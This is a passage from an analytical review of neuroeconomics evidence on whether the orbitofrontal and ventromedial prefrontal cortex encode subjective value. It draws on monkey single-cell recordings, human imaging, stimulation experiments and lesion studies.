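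The shape of the indifference curves made a cell less likely to pass the test by chance. Monkeys often preferred a bundle halfway between two equally good bundles to either of them. A cell that added up the two drinks at a fixed exchange rate would fire equally for all three bundles. The example cell in Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' paper fired more for the halfway bundle, in line with the monkey's choices.

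The cells matched the monkeys' choices closely on average but only loosely in individual cases. For all five pairs of drinks, the average exchange rate implied by the cells and the rate implied by the choices fell within each other's margins of error. From case to case, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.37, so one accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. A population of cells could still carry a precise value if their individual errors cancel out, though some other circuit would have to average them.

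To follow indifference curves, responses also need only rank the bundles correctly. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues note that responses could match this ranking without matching choice probabilities numerically. They tested another property of a ranking, that the best of three bundles should remain the best when the third is no longer available. In 30 of 56 cells, the response was strongest for the best bundle in both situations. In 14 of those 30, however, the size of the responses changed when the third bundle was removed, so their order was more stable than their size.

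A monkey's preferences also change as it drinks. After a lot of grape juice, it will give up less blackcurrant for more grape, and its indifference curves shift. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2020), in *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons code utility changes during natural reward consumption*, found that the neurons' responses shifted with the curves. This is evidence against the idea that the cells respond to the quantities shown on the screen, because those quantities are the same before and after.

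### Reading value from a single trial

Most of these results come from averages over many trials, which cannot show what happens during a single decision. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from groups of OFC cells at once, along with the slower electrical signals around them. Their monkeys learned that pictures stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, with two pictures for each amount. In separate blocks, the pictures stood for four levels of another reward.

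Rich and Wallis trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, to tell from the activity which of the four values a picture had. They then applied it moment by moment to trials in which the monkey chose between two pictures. The activity alternated between the patterns for the two options' values, and the course of this alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver. This fits the view that the OFC takes part in comparing the options.

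The classifier result is weaker evidence for a scale of value. Each pattern belonged to one of four categories, which a memorised ranking of the pictures would also supply. Hayden and Niv object that the activity may have reflected which outcome was on offer rather than how good it was. Using two pictures for each amount partly answers this, because the classifier could not succeed just by recognising pictures. However, both pictures still led to the same outcome. A stronger test would train the classifier on juice and see whether it could then decode the value of a different reward that the monkey liked equally well.

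### What else the cells might carry

Hayden and Niv point out that most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and that many of the rest fire less as value rises. The unrelated cells are not a serious problem, since nobody expects every cell in a region to do the same job. The cells that fire less are also compatible with a value signal. Wu and Glimcher's formula is firing rate = a + b × utility, and these cells have a negative b.

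Cells that fire less as preference increases are a problem for Wu and Glimcher's definition of subjective value as the average firing rate of a population. Of the 139 cells that followed indifference curves when the alternative was worthless, 98 fired more as preference increased and 41 fired less. If all their slopes were equally steep, the group's average rate would change only about 0.4 times as much as a single cell's rate. Glimcher therefore needs either to separate the two kinds of cell or to accept that the average is a weaker version of the signal.

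Hayden and Niv think that some cells rise and others fall because the cells encode the identity of the item rather than its value. Suppose each cell fires at an arbitrary rate for each of three juices. The three rates can fall in six possible orders, one of which rises with the monkey's preference and one of which falls with it. A third of the cells would then look like value cells, half of them rising and half falling, even though none of them encoded value.

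This is a good objection to experiments with very few options. It is weaker against the bundle recordings, in which each cell was tested with at least nine bundles and 15 on average, because arbitrary firing rates for nine items would match a ranking, rising or falling, in only 2 of 362,880 possible orders. Chance would also produce about as many falling cells as rising ones, but rising cells outnumbered falling ones by more than two to one. The juice experiment varied the amounts as well as the flavours, and it found chosen juice cells, which encode identity, alongside the cells that encode value.

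A further difficulty is mixed selectivity, the tendency of a single cell to respond to a combination of variables. Hayden and Niv report that neuroscientists increasingly regard this as how the prefrontal cortex normally works. The 2019 rat study instead found that cells fell into distinct types, each of which matched one variable in a simple model of choice, such as confidence. But even clear categories can depend on the task. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes recordings from 786 OFC cells while monkeys chose between juices with high or low action costs. Some cells followed the value of a particular juice, and others followed the value of whichever option carried a particular cost.

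Cells that mix value with other information can carry value collectively. For example, one cell might fire 10 + value impulses, plus 5 more when the offer is grape juice, while another fires 10 + value impulses, plus 5 more when it is apple juice. Neither cell gives the value on its own, but for either juice their sum is 25 + 2 × value, so a circuit that added them would have a clean value signal. However, an experimenter can add them on a computer, so finding value in the sum does not show that any circuit in the brain computes it.

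Pastor-Bernier and colleagues used a classifier to tell better bundles from worse ones based on the recordings. It was over 80% accurate with the cells that had passed the study's tests, and less accurate but still better than chance with cells that appeared to respond neither to bundles nor to either drink. Successful decoding therefore shows that the activity contains information about preference, but not that the brain uses that information as a value.

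Some cells also seem to reflect a comparison between options. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many cells signaled the difference in value when the second appeared. A difference of two drops doesn't show whether the options are worth three and one or ten and eight. Hayden and Niv take such signals to suggest that the OFC holds relative preferences, but the brain needs some information about both options to compute a difference.

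Another experiment with successive offers supports the view that the brain computes values before choosing. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys chose less accurately when the offers came one at a time, and that the offer value signals were weaker in those trials. If the signals were a by-product of choice, there would be less reason to expect them to be weaker when choices are less accurate. This is still a correlation, and distraction might cause both the poor choices and the weaker signals.

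### An additivity test

Hayden and Niv propose an experiment whose results would be harder to explain away. A monkey learns that one picture stands for 0.05 ml of juice and another for 0.10 ml. The experimenter then offers two 0.05 ml pictures together for the first time. If the cells encode value, they should respond to the pair much as they do to the 0.10 ml picture. There would be no reason to expect this if they encoded the identity of items, because the pair is a new item.

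A cell can pass this test without doubling its firing rate. If it fires 20 times a second for 0.05 ml and 30 times for 0.10 ml, it should fire 30 times for a pair of 0.05 ml rewards, and a rate of 40 would count against it. Passing would not establish that the cell encodes value, because a cell that followed the total amount of juice would also pass. A better test would combine different goods. For the monkey that values one drop of grape juice as much as three of apple, one drop of grape plus three of apple might be expected to match two of grape or six of apple. However, monkeys often like mixtures more than such sums predict, so the experimenter would have to measure the mixture's value from the monkey's choices.

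People come to prefer things merely because they have seen them often. Hayden and Niv also argue that a true value signal should stay the same when preference changes in this way. They note that OFC activity does change when experimenters shift preferences by methods that should not affect economic value. A realist can reply that exposure makes an option worth more to the chooser, but she would then have to explain how value and preference could ever differ.

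Hayden and Niv wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had run the additivity test. The 2019 bundle experiment by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues comes close, because the cells responded alike to 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and to a mixture of blackcurrant and grape that the monkey liked equally. They also checked 585 responses to bundles they had not used to plot the cells' indifference curves, and more than 90% fell within the expected margin. These bundles were new to the analysis but not necessarily to the monkeys, which had to see each one repeatedly so that the experimenters could average the responses. Testing a new combination requires recording from enough cells at once to read the response the first time it appears, as Rich and Wallis did for single trials.

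## Brain imaging in people

Researchers can offer people choices that they couldn't explain to a monkey, such as whether to take $20 today or $40 next month. A scanner also covers the whole brain at once, though its measurements are much coarser than an electrode's.

Sripada concludes from the imaging work that activity in the ventral striatum and vmPFC increases with the expected value of what is on offer, that it does so for goods ranging from food to moral outcomes, and that it predicts the rates at which people trade one good for another. The last claim is the most important to the case for a common currency and the hardest to test.

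### Money now or money later

Early imaging studies of decisions mostly compared brain activity with objective features of an offer, such as the size of a reward or the delay before it. But people weigh these features differently, so Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, looked for activity that matched each person's own valuation. On every trial, participants chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum later. The size and delay of the later sum varied across trials.

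Most people value a sum of money less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. A common formula is

subjective value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose two people are offered $40 in 30 days. If one has a k of 0.01 per day, the offer is worth 40 ÷ 1.3 to her, or about $31, so she waits for it. If the other has a k of 0.1, the offer is worth only 40 ÷ 4, or $10, and he takes the $20. Brain activity that followed the amount or the delay would be the same in both of them. Activity that followed subjective value would be about three times as far above its baseline in her as in him, if their scales were otherwise alike.

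Kable and Glimcher estimated each participant's discount curve from their choices, then searched the brain for activity that rose and fell with the resulting values. They found it in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Curves fitted to activity in these regions closely resembled those fitted to choices, so activity fell faster with delay in impatient people than in patient ones.

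The result also counted against a rival theory, in which one brain system responds mainly to immediate rewards, another values all rewards, and people choose impatiently when the first has more influence than the second. The regions Kable and Glimcher identified were part of the first system in that theory, yet their activity followed the value of delayed rewards.

The experiment is good evidence against the view that these regions respond only to objective amounts and delays, but the abstract's claim of "unambiguous evidence" that the brain explicitly represents subjective value is too strong. The subjective values came from the same people's choices, so the result does not answer the constructivist objection. The design also can't separate the value of the later offer from the difference between the two offers, because the other offer was fixed at $20. When the later offer's subjective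 value rises from $25 to $31, its advantage over the $20 also rises by $6, from $5 to $11.

People also don't seem to have one discount rate for everything. *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* reports that participants discounted food more steeply than money, and that a person's rates for the two were unrelated (a correlation of −0.09). This is compatible with a common currency, since food may lose value faster with delay and still be valued on the same scale as money. But a curve fitted to someone's choices about money doesn't show how she values delayed rewards in general.

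In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, vmPFC activity rose with the discounted value of rewards, while activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, rose with the discounted cost of effort and punishment. To decide whether a reward is worth the effort, a person needs to compare the two on one scale. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up on the midline, may combine them, because its activity fell with reward and rose with effort. However, the experimenters compared activity with the difference between the chosen and the unchosen option, so the same patterns would appear if the region were simply more active when the options were close and the decision was hard.

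### Bids, lotteries and exchange rates

To compare unlike goods, experimenters need to know what each is worth to the participant. One method is an auction in which the participant states the most she would pay for an item and the experimenter draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at that price, and otherwise she keeps her money. This rewards honest bidding, because bidding too high could make her pay more than the item is worth to her, and bidding too low could make her miss a bargain. An advantage of bids over values inferred from choices is that the experimenter gets a sum of money for every item without having to fit a model.

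Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people as they made real buying decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. For all three kinds of good, the same area of the vmPFC was more active the more a person valued the item.

A common scale requires equal activity for equally wanted options, which overlap of this kind does not establish. Suppose someone is indifferent between $4 and a plate of sushi. If the signal in her vmPFC rises by 0.1% for the money and 0.2% for the sushi, the region responds to the value of both, but a circuit that picked the option with the larger signal would choose sushi every time.

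Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, tested whether the brain represents the values of different goods on a common scale. Hungry and thirsty participants made risky choices for money, food and water, in and out of the scanner. People who avoided risk with money tended to avoid it with food and water too. Partly separate brain networks tracked the values of food and money. The hypothalamus, a small structure that regulates hunger and thirst, mainly tracked food, and the posterior cingulate mainly tracked money. Areas in the vmPFC and the striatum tracked the value of both, but the results showed a common scale suitable for choosing between them only in the vmPFC.

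This is much better evidence than overlap alone. It also narrows the claim, because two of the three regions in the delay experiment no longer seem to represent the value of all goods on a common scale. The failure to find a common scale in the striatum could be due to too little data.

Walasek and Brown doubt that people use a common currency, but their *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes similar results. Activity in the back part of the vmPFC and OFC appears to track the rate at which people trade money for views of attractive faces. Macaques made a similar trade when they gave up juice to see pictures of other macaques.

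On another view, the brain represents rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the brain needs to keep track of which reward is on offer, because an animal that knew only a reward's value would not know whether to chew it or drink it. In the imaging experiment it cites, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced OFC activity that covered the same range. Equal ranges would make rewards easier to compare, but they could misrepresent preferences. If the best taste and the best warmth both produced the maximum response, the signal would be wrong for a person who strongly preferred the taste.

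### Pooling the studies

Imaging experiments are often small. Several in this section scanned fewer than 30 people, so a single result may be a fluke. Two meta-analyses addressed this by combining the results of many studies. They took the coordinates where each study reported value-related activity and tested whether these locations clustered more tightly than chance would produce.

Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled 206 studies in 2013. In the vmPFC and the front part of the ventral striatum, most reported effects were positive, meaning that activity rose with value. This held when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for both money and basic rewards such as food. In the anterior insula, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and parts of the striatum and thalamus, positive and negative effects were both reported more often than expected by chance. Bartra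 and colleagues suggest that activity there follows a U-shaped curve, highest for very good and very bad outcomes.

The following year John Clithero and Antonio Rangel published an analysis of 81 studies. They identified the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate as the core regions across tasks, kinds of reward and stages of a decision. They found a gradient within the vmPFC, with concrete rewards such as food towards the back and abstract ones such as money towards the front. Levy and Glimcher had also used a meta-analysis in 2012 to single out part of the vmPFC.

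So the locations are about as well established as anything in human brain imaging. But a meta-analysis reflects any bias in the studies it pools. Researchers who expect to find value signals in the vmPFC often search only there, which lets them use a more lenient statistical threshold than a whole-brain search requires. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, a whole-brain search found value signals in the outer part of the OFC and in the parietal cortex. The vmPFC's value signal appeared only when the experimenters examined that region specifically, using boundaries from an earlier meta-analysis. This doesn't mean the signal is spurious, but the 206 studies aren't fully independent evidence for its location.

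### Why overlap does not show one neural code

A signal averaged over neighbouring points of the image, called voxels, does not show whether the same cells respond to the value of both food and money or separate food cells and money cells lie side by side. The pattern across the voxels sometimes reveals separate cells. Here are invented signals from two voxels.

| Offer | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
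|---|---|---|---|
| Food, low value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food, high value | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Money, low value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money, high value | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average rises from 1 to 2 for both goods, so an ordinary analysis would identify the region as encoding the value of both food and money. But a classifier trained on the food trials would learn that a high value means a strong signal in voxel 1, so it would classify every money offer as low. If the region used one code for both goods, the classifier would work on money as well.

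Experimenters ran this test on 13 people, who bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of getting each of 120 items. The items were 40 foods, 40 sums of money and 40 non-food consumer goods. The classifier had to tell items with high bids from items with low bids. Using activity in one part of the vmPFC, on the inner wall of the frontal lobe above the OFC, it succeeded when trained on any one kind of good and tested on either of the others.

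Lower down, in the medial OFC, the codes were specific to one kind of good. A classifier could read the value of food from an area towards the back and the value of trinkets from one further forward, but neither area's code worked for the other goods. No area had a code for money alone, perhaps because money has no taste or texture for a specialised code to represent, or because the value of a sum is printed on the screen and needs no working out.

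These results fit a two-stage process in which the brain first values goods by their particular features and then puts them on a general scale. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, reach a similar view from a wider set of studies. They link OFC signals to the features of an option and describe vmPFC signals as more general.

A participant who bid nothing pressed no button, so the classifier might have detected preparation for a movement rather than value. When the experimenters left out the zero bids, the effect held only at a more lenient threshold, partly because they had less data. But it also appeared in the recordings from Chib and colleagues, whose participants had to press a button on every trial.

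Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, varied the sense through which people learned about an offer. Their participants chose between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery, which they either read on a screen or heard through headphones. Shuster and Levy calculated the subjective value of a lottery as

probability × amount^α

where α is a person's attitude to risk, estimated from her choices. An α of 0.5 gives the same square-root curve as Glimcher's account of juice, so a 45% chance of 50 shekels is worth about as much to such a person as a certain 10, although it pays 22.5 on average.

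The front part of the vmPFC followed subjective value whether people saw or heard the lotteries. A classifier trained on lotteries that people had seen could decode the value of lotteries they had heard, and the reverse also worked. Visual and auditory areas responded to value too, but only for offers that came through their own sense. The result is strong evidence that the vmPFC signal does not depend on whether an offer is seen or heard, but all the lotteries paid money, so the study did not test whether the signal is shared across different kinds of goods. Shuster and Levy also dropped eight of the 43 people who began the study because their choices looked random or their attitude to risk changed between sessions. This left an unusually consistent sample, and a signal of subjective value may be easiest to find in people whose choices fit the formula used to calculate it.

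A classifier can succeed even if the brain encodes the values of food and money separately. If food cells and money cells were distributed across the voxels in the same proportions, each voxel would respond to both goods, and a classifier trained on one would work on the other, although no single cell responded to both. Sorting items into high and low value is also easier than pricing them. A classifier might well succeed in a region whose signal rose twice as steeply for food as for money, but that signal would give the wrong exchange rate between them.

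The results of the bidding experiment also don't fit Wu and Glimcher's definition of subjective value, which ties it to the averaged BOLD signal. The analysts removed the averaged value signal before training the classifier, so the classifier was using a different signal from the one in the definition. The two kinds of signal coincided in much of the upper vmPFC but were largely independent in the medial OFC. This suggests that the brain may hold information about value in several forms, and the theory covers only one of them.

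### Surprise, salience and attention

The evidence from overlap and from classifiers depends on the signal representing value. Rangel and Clithero argue in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* that a correlation with value is not enough to establish this, and they review the main alternative explanations.

One alternative explanation is surprise. Suppose the items in an experiment are worth €2 on average to a participant. An item worth €3 is then €1 better than she expected, and an item worth €1 is €1 worse. The brain's learning signals respond to such differences. Because the average is constant, the surprise always equals the item's value minus €2, so surprise and value are perfectly correlated. Other alternatives include the direct pleasure of seeing an attractive face, and the time a decision takes, since a region that is active for longer produces a larger BOLD signal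 even if nothing else differs.

Rangel and Clithero recommend adding trials in which people see the same items but make no choice. They expect a value signal to appear only when people choose, and a direct emotional response to the items to appear in both kinds of trial.

The best-known alternative to value is salience, which is how much something matters or catches the attention. As outcomes go from very good to very bad, value keeps falling, while salience falls until outcomes are neutral and then rises again. Experimenters can therefore separate the two only by including bad outcomes. The studies that trained a classifier on one good and tested it on another used only rewards, so they could not separate value from salience.

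*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an experiment designed to separate value from salience. Eighteen people saw shapes that predicted money gains of $1 to $100, money losses, pictures of pleasant faces or electric shocks to the ankle, each at four levels. They rated how pleasant each shape was from 1 to 9. The rating was the measure of value, and its squared distance from the neutral point, 5, was the measure of salience. A shape rated 2 and a shape rated 8 therefore differ greatly in value but have the same salience, 9. Participants rated the shapes instead of choosing between them, to keep signals of comparison out of the data.

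Activity in the vmPFC followed value and showed no reliable relation to salience. In the ventral striatum it followed both, and in the anterior insula it followed only salience. These results support reading vmPFC activity as a value signal, but they make ventral striatum activity harder to read that way, though many studies treat the two regions as equally involved in valuation. The evidence that vmPFC activity is unrelated to salience is weak, because with 18 people a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance. Patterns of vmPFC activity also carried information about whether a shape predicted a face, a shock or money, so the region represents more than value.

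Two other experiments with bad outcomes support the same conclusion. In *Appetitive and Aversive Goal Values Are Encoded in the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex*, people bid to eat foods they liked and to avoid eating foods they disliked, and activity in one area of the medial OFC correlated with both kinds of value. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, participants could win or lose money, or receive apple juice or an unpleasant salty liquid. Signals for money and juice partly overlapped in the vmPFC, while activity in the right anterior insula fell as the expected reward rose.

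Attention is a harder problem, because it may be part of how the signal works. In 2011, Seung-Lark Lim, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel controlled which of two items people looked at during a choice. Activity in the vmPFC followed the value of the item they were looking at minus the value of the other one, so it changed when their gaze moved, even though the value of each item stayed the same. Such a signal could still guide choices, but it is not a fixed number attached to each option. To infer a person's utility for an apple from it, a researcher would have to know where the person was looking.

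### Predicting choices from activity without choice

Most of these studies infer value from a person's choices or bids and then find brain activity that matches it. A better design measures activity when people have no decision to make and then uses it to predict their later choices.

In *Choice from non-choice* (2011), Ifat Levy, Glimcher and two colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at consumer goods one at a time, without choosing between them. Afterwards, outside the scanner, the same people chose between the goods. Activity in regions of the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex predicted these choices better than chance. The experimenters had defined the regions in advance, so the prediction could have failed, as a test of Glimcher's hard theory requires.

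In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel attempted a harder kind of prediction. They fitted a model relating choices to brain responses recorded while no choice was being made, then used it to predict choices about new items and choices by new groups of people. The predictions for new people are especially interesting because they require brain activity to relate to preference in a similar way across people. The researchers claimed only that their predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach was feasible.

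A random guess about which of two goods someone will choose is right half the time, and asking her to rate the goods or finding out which is more popular gives better predictions. A scanner is worth its cost for forecasting sales only if it predicts more accurately than these methods. Realists about utility aren't trying to forecast sales, and they can accept modest accuracy because scanner noise would weaken the predictions even if the underlying signal determined every choice.

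Ryan Webb, Levy, Glimcher and colleagues worked out this last point in *Neural random utility* (2019), which puts measured brain activity in the place that utility occupies in a random utility model. In a common version of such models, the probability of choosing one option over another is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is the difference between them and β is how sharply choice responds to it. With a β of 2, a difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 1 gives 88%. The size of the difference in activity therefore matters as well as its direction. There are two kinds of noise in such data. Variation in the brain's own signal makes people choose inconsistently, whereas variation in the scanner makes only the measurement worse. An analyst who ignores the scanner's share will find a smaller β and conclude that the signal has less to do with choice than it does.

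These experiments largely avoid the circularity but not the confounds. People probably pay more attention to goods they like and find them more pleasant to look at, so brain activity that reflected attention or pleasure would also predict their choices. By Rangel and Clithero's test, a response that appears when people have nothing to choose looks more like a direct emotional reaction than a value computed for a decision. Alternatively, the brain may value things automatically, even when there is no choice to make. Either explanation would allow the same predictions, but Glimcher has only the second in mind.

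### Value or closeness to the goal

In nearly every experiment so far, participants had to get what they liked best, so the best option was also the one that fitted the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, Romy Frömer and colleagues (2019) separated the two by asking people to pick the best option from a set on some trials and the worst on others. They ran three behavioural experiments and one in the scanner. If valuation activity reflects how good the options are, the instruction should make little difference, but if it reflects how well an option serves the current goal, an awful option should produce a strong response when the task is to find the worst.

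How well the options fit the person's goal accounted for most of both the behaviour and the brain activity. Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals for expected reward, so the brain registers how good the options are. But much of the activity that earlier studies attributed to value seems to reflect fit with the goal.

Other results had already shown that the vmPFC signal depends on what people are trying to do. *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009) reported that when dieters made real decisions about food, vmPFC activity reflected both taste and healthiness in those who exercised self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people controlled themselves, and its activity rose and fell with that of the vmPFC. Vaidya and Fellows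 cite similar shifts when experimenters told people to think about taste or health. They conclude that the signal can reflect how well options serve a higher goal, rather than how pleasant they are regardless of the task.

Realists about utility can easily accept the dieting results, because utility covers more than taste, and someone who cares about her health does value a salad more. The results from trials where participants pick the worst option are harder for them to explain. They could say that a participant on those trials wants to answer correctly, so pointing to the worst item has the highest utility. But the signal would then measure the utility of acts rather than goods, and it could not show how much a chocolate bar is worth to her.

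An interpretation less favorable to utility is that the vmPFC tracks how well something answers whatever question the person has in mind. Researchers could separate the interpretations by scanning people while they judged something they had no stake in, such as which of several lines is shortest. If the same activity rose for the shortest line, it would be hard to keep calling it a signal of preference, even though it would still predict which snack people chose when they were deciding which one they wanted.

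## Stimulation, inactivation and brain damage

Recordings and scans can show that a value signal predicts choices, but they can't show whether it helps cause them. A passenger could use a car's speedometer to predict fairly well when the car will arrive, but turning the needle by hand would not make the car go faster. To find out whether a value signal affects choices, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether choices change with it.

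Researchers test whether value signals affect choice by passing a small electric current through an electrode in a monkey's brain, or by briefly silencing cells in rodents. In people, they mostly study patients who have lost the relevant tissue to a stroke, a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery. A shift in choice that the experimenter predicted from the signal is better evidence of such an effect than a general disruption of choice.

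### Electric current in the monkey OFC

The method comes from research on vision. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated an area of the monkey brain in which cells that respond to the same direction of motion lie close together. Weak current at one spot made the monkeys more likely to report motion in that spot's direction, and later work showed that strong current disrupted their judgements. This approach can't be applied directly to the OFC, because the cells for grape juice and apple juice are mixed together and any current reaches both.

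Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), led by Padoa-Schioppa, found two ways round this problem in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*. In the first experiment, two monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other, each for half a second with a half-second gap, and then looked towards the one they wanted. On about half the trials, the experimenters passed a strong current, usually 125 microamps, into the OFC during one of the offers. This made the monkeys favour the other offer, but the average exchange rate between the juices did not change systematically.

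The current therefore seems to have interfered with valuing whichever offer was on the screen. One explanation from Ballesta and colleagues is that strong current takes over some of the cells, which then send the same output whatever the monkey sees. For example, if the grape and apple offers are each worth 8 and the current takes over a quarter of the cells while grape juice is on the screen, the remaining cells signal a value of only 6 for the grape juice. The cells taken over add the same amount to both juices, which cancels out, so the monkey in effect compares 6 with 8 and tends to choose apple.

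Current during the second offer also made choices more variable, but current during the first did not. The monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, so Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current had disturbed the comparison. If it had only made the values noisier, current during the first offer should have made choices more variable too. Discomfort or distraction would not easily explain the difference either, and the monkeys were no more likely to abandon a trial when the current was on. At 50 microamps the monkeys still favoured the offer they had seen without current, though less strongly, and at 25 there was no reliable effect.

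The second experiment tried to raise the value signals instead of disrupting them. Weak current makes cells near the electrode fire a little faster. About three quarters of offer value cells fire more as value rises, so the net effect should resemble a small improvement in both offers. Equal improvements would not change the monkey's choices, so any predicted change in choices depends on range adaptation. These cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer, so one extra impulse represents more value when the range is wide.

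Take the monkey that values one drop of grape juice as much as three of apple, and measure value in drops of apple. Suppose the grape offers in a session are worth between 0 and 12, the apple offers are worth between 0 and 6, and each group of cells covers its range with 20 impulses per second. If the current adds 2 impulses per second to both groups, it adds a tenth of each range, which is 1.2 for grape and 0.6 for apple. One drop of grape now counts as 4.2 instead of 3. The monkey should be indifferent between it and 3.6 drops of apple, which also count as 4.2. If the ranges were the other way round, the point of indifference would fall to 2.4 drops. In general,

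change in exchange rate = (added firing ÷ firing range) × (range of grape values − range of apple values)

Two monkeys, one of which had also taken part in the first experiment, chose between offers that appeared together for a second. On about half the trials, a 50-microamp current flowed throughout that second. Over 97 sessions, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range of values, as predicted. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so that difference accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift. Ballesta and colleagues expected some scatter, because the current does not work equally well in every session.

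The most convincing evidence comes from 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions. Within each pair, the experimenters left the electrode in place and used the same two juices, but changed the amounts so that the difference in ranges changed. The shift in choice usually changed in the predicted direction, which neither the juices nor the electrode's position can explain. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when the offers are better, and their choices did not become more variable.

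Ballesta and colleagues found that the effect was larger in the 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. This is evidence against the objection that the current confused the monkeys and they fell back on the juice they usually chose, which tended to be the one with the wider range.

This is the best evidence so far that choice depends on value signals. However, the experiment tested a prediction about the direction of the shift but not its size, which depends on how many impulses the current added. Like the recordings, the results also leave open whether offer value cells track only the amount of one juice. Suppose the grape cells encoded only the number of drops of grape juice, and a later circuit multiplied this by three. In the example, the grape offers would range from 0 to 4 drops, so a tenth of the range would be 0.4 drops, which the later circuit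 would convert to a value of 1.2. The monkey's choices would shift by exactly the same amount as if the cells encoded value.

In a press release, WashU Medicine, the experimenters' medical school, described the values computed in the OFC as a necessary part of making a choice. Stimulation can't establish that they are necessary, because a region can influence a choice that the brain could have made without it. Padoa-Schioppa said in the release that this circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, and probably for decisions about careers and marriage. An experiment on three monkeys choosing between juices is too narrow to support that claim. He and his colleagues later found, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, that weak current can disrupt the comparison of offers, which suggests that the OFC takes part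 in comparing values as well as representing them.

### People with damage to the vmPFC

In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked patients to choose between pairs of famous people, pairs of colours and pairs of foods. Patients with vmPFC damage were more likely than others to choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates transitivity.

These choices were hypothetical. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, applied a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, to choices between real foods. The axiom applies to people spending a budget. For example, suppose a woman has $8 to spend on chocolate bars and cartons of juice on each of two days, and the prices change overnight.

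| | Price of a bar | Price of a juice | Cost of 2 bars and 3 juices | Cost of 3 bars and 2 juices | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $8 | $7 | 2 bars and 3 juices |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $7 | $8 | 3 bars and 2 juices |

On Monday she bought two bars and three juices, although she could have bought three bars and two juices and had a dollar left for a fourth bar. If she always prefers more food to less, she must prefer the basket she bought to three bars and two juices. On Tuesday she bought three bars and two juices, although she could have bought Monday's basket and had a dollar left for a fourth juice, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function fits both choices. Buying two bars and four juices on Tuesday would not have created a contradiction. The generalized axiom extends this test to any number of budgets and rules out cycles of preference among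 several baskets.

Someone's purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a theorist could describe a person as maximising anything. Patients with vmPFC damage were more likely to violate it, and Camille and colleagues concluded that the region plays a critical role in choices that maximise value.

But a violation can have two different causes. The woman might have no stable values and buy according to whatever rule occurs to her, or she might like the two baskets almost equally, so that a small change of mood changes her choice from one day to the next. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012), which followed up both experiments, favoured an explanation of the second kind, in which the patients' values fluctuate from trial to trial.

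Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. They tested 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each person chose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate brands and between gambles, with 15 repetitions of each pair. The analysis assumed that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment but that the ranking can change from one choice to the next. This implies that for any three options,

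P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of the time that the person chooses one option over the other. Someone who takes A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must therefore take A over C at least 60% of the time. If she took it only 40% of the time, changes of mind could not explain her choices.

No patient with vmPFC damage showed a statistically significant violation of this rule in any category. The few significant violations came from healthy people and one patient with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up until the person decides. Only the amount of noise in the model differed reliably between the groups. It was 0.12 in the patients with vmPFC damage, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in the other patients. The researchers concluded that the vmPFC keeps preferences stable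 but isn't needed for rational choice.

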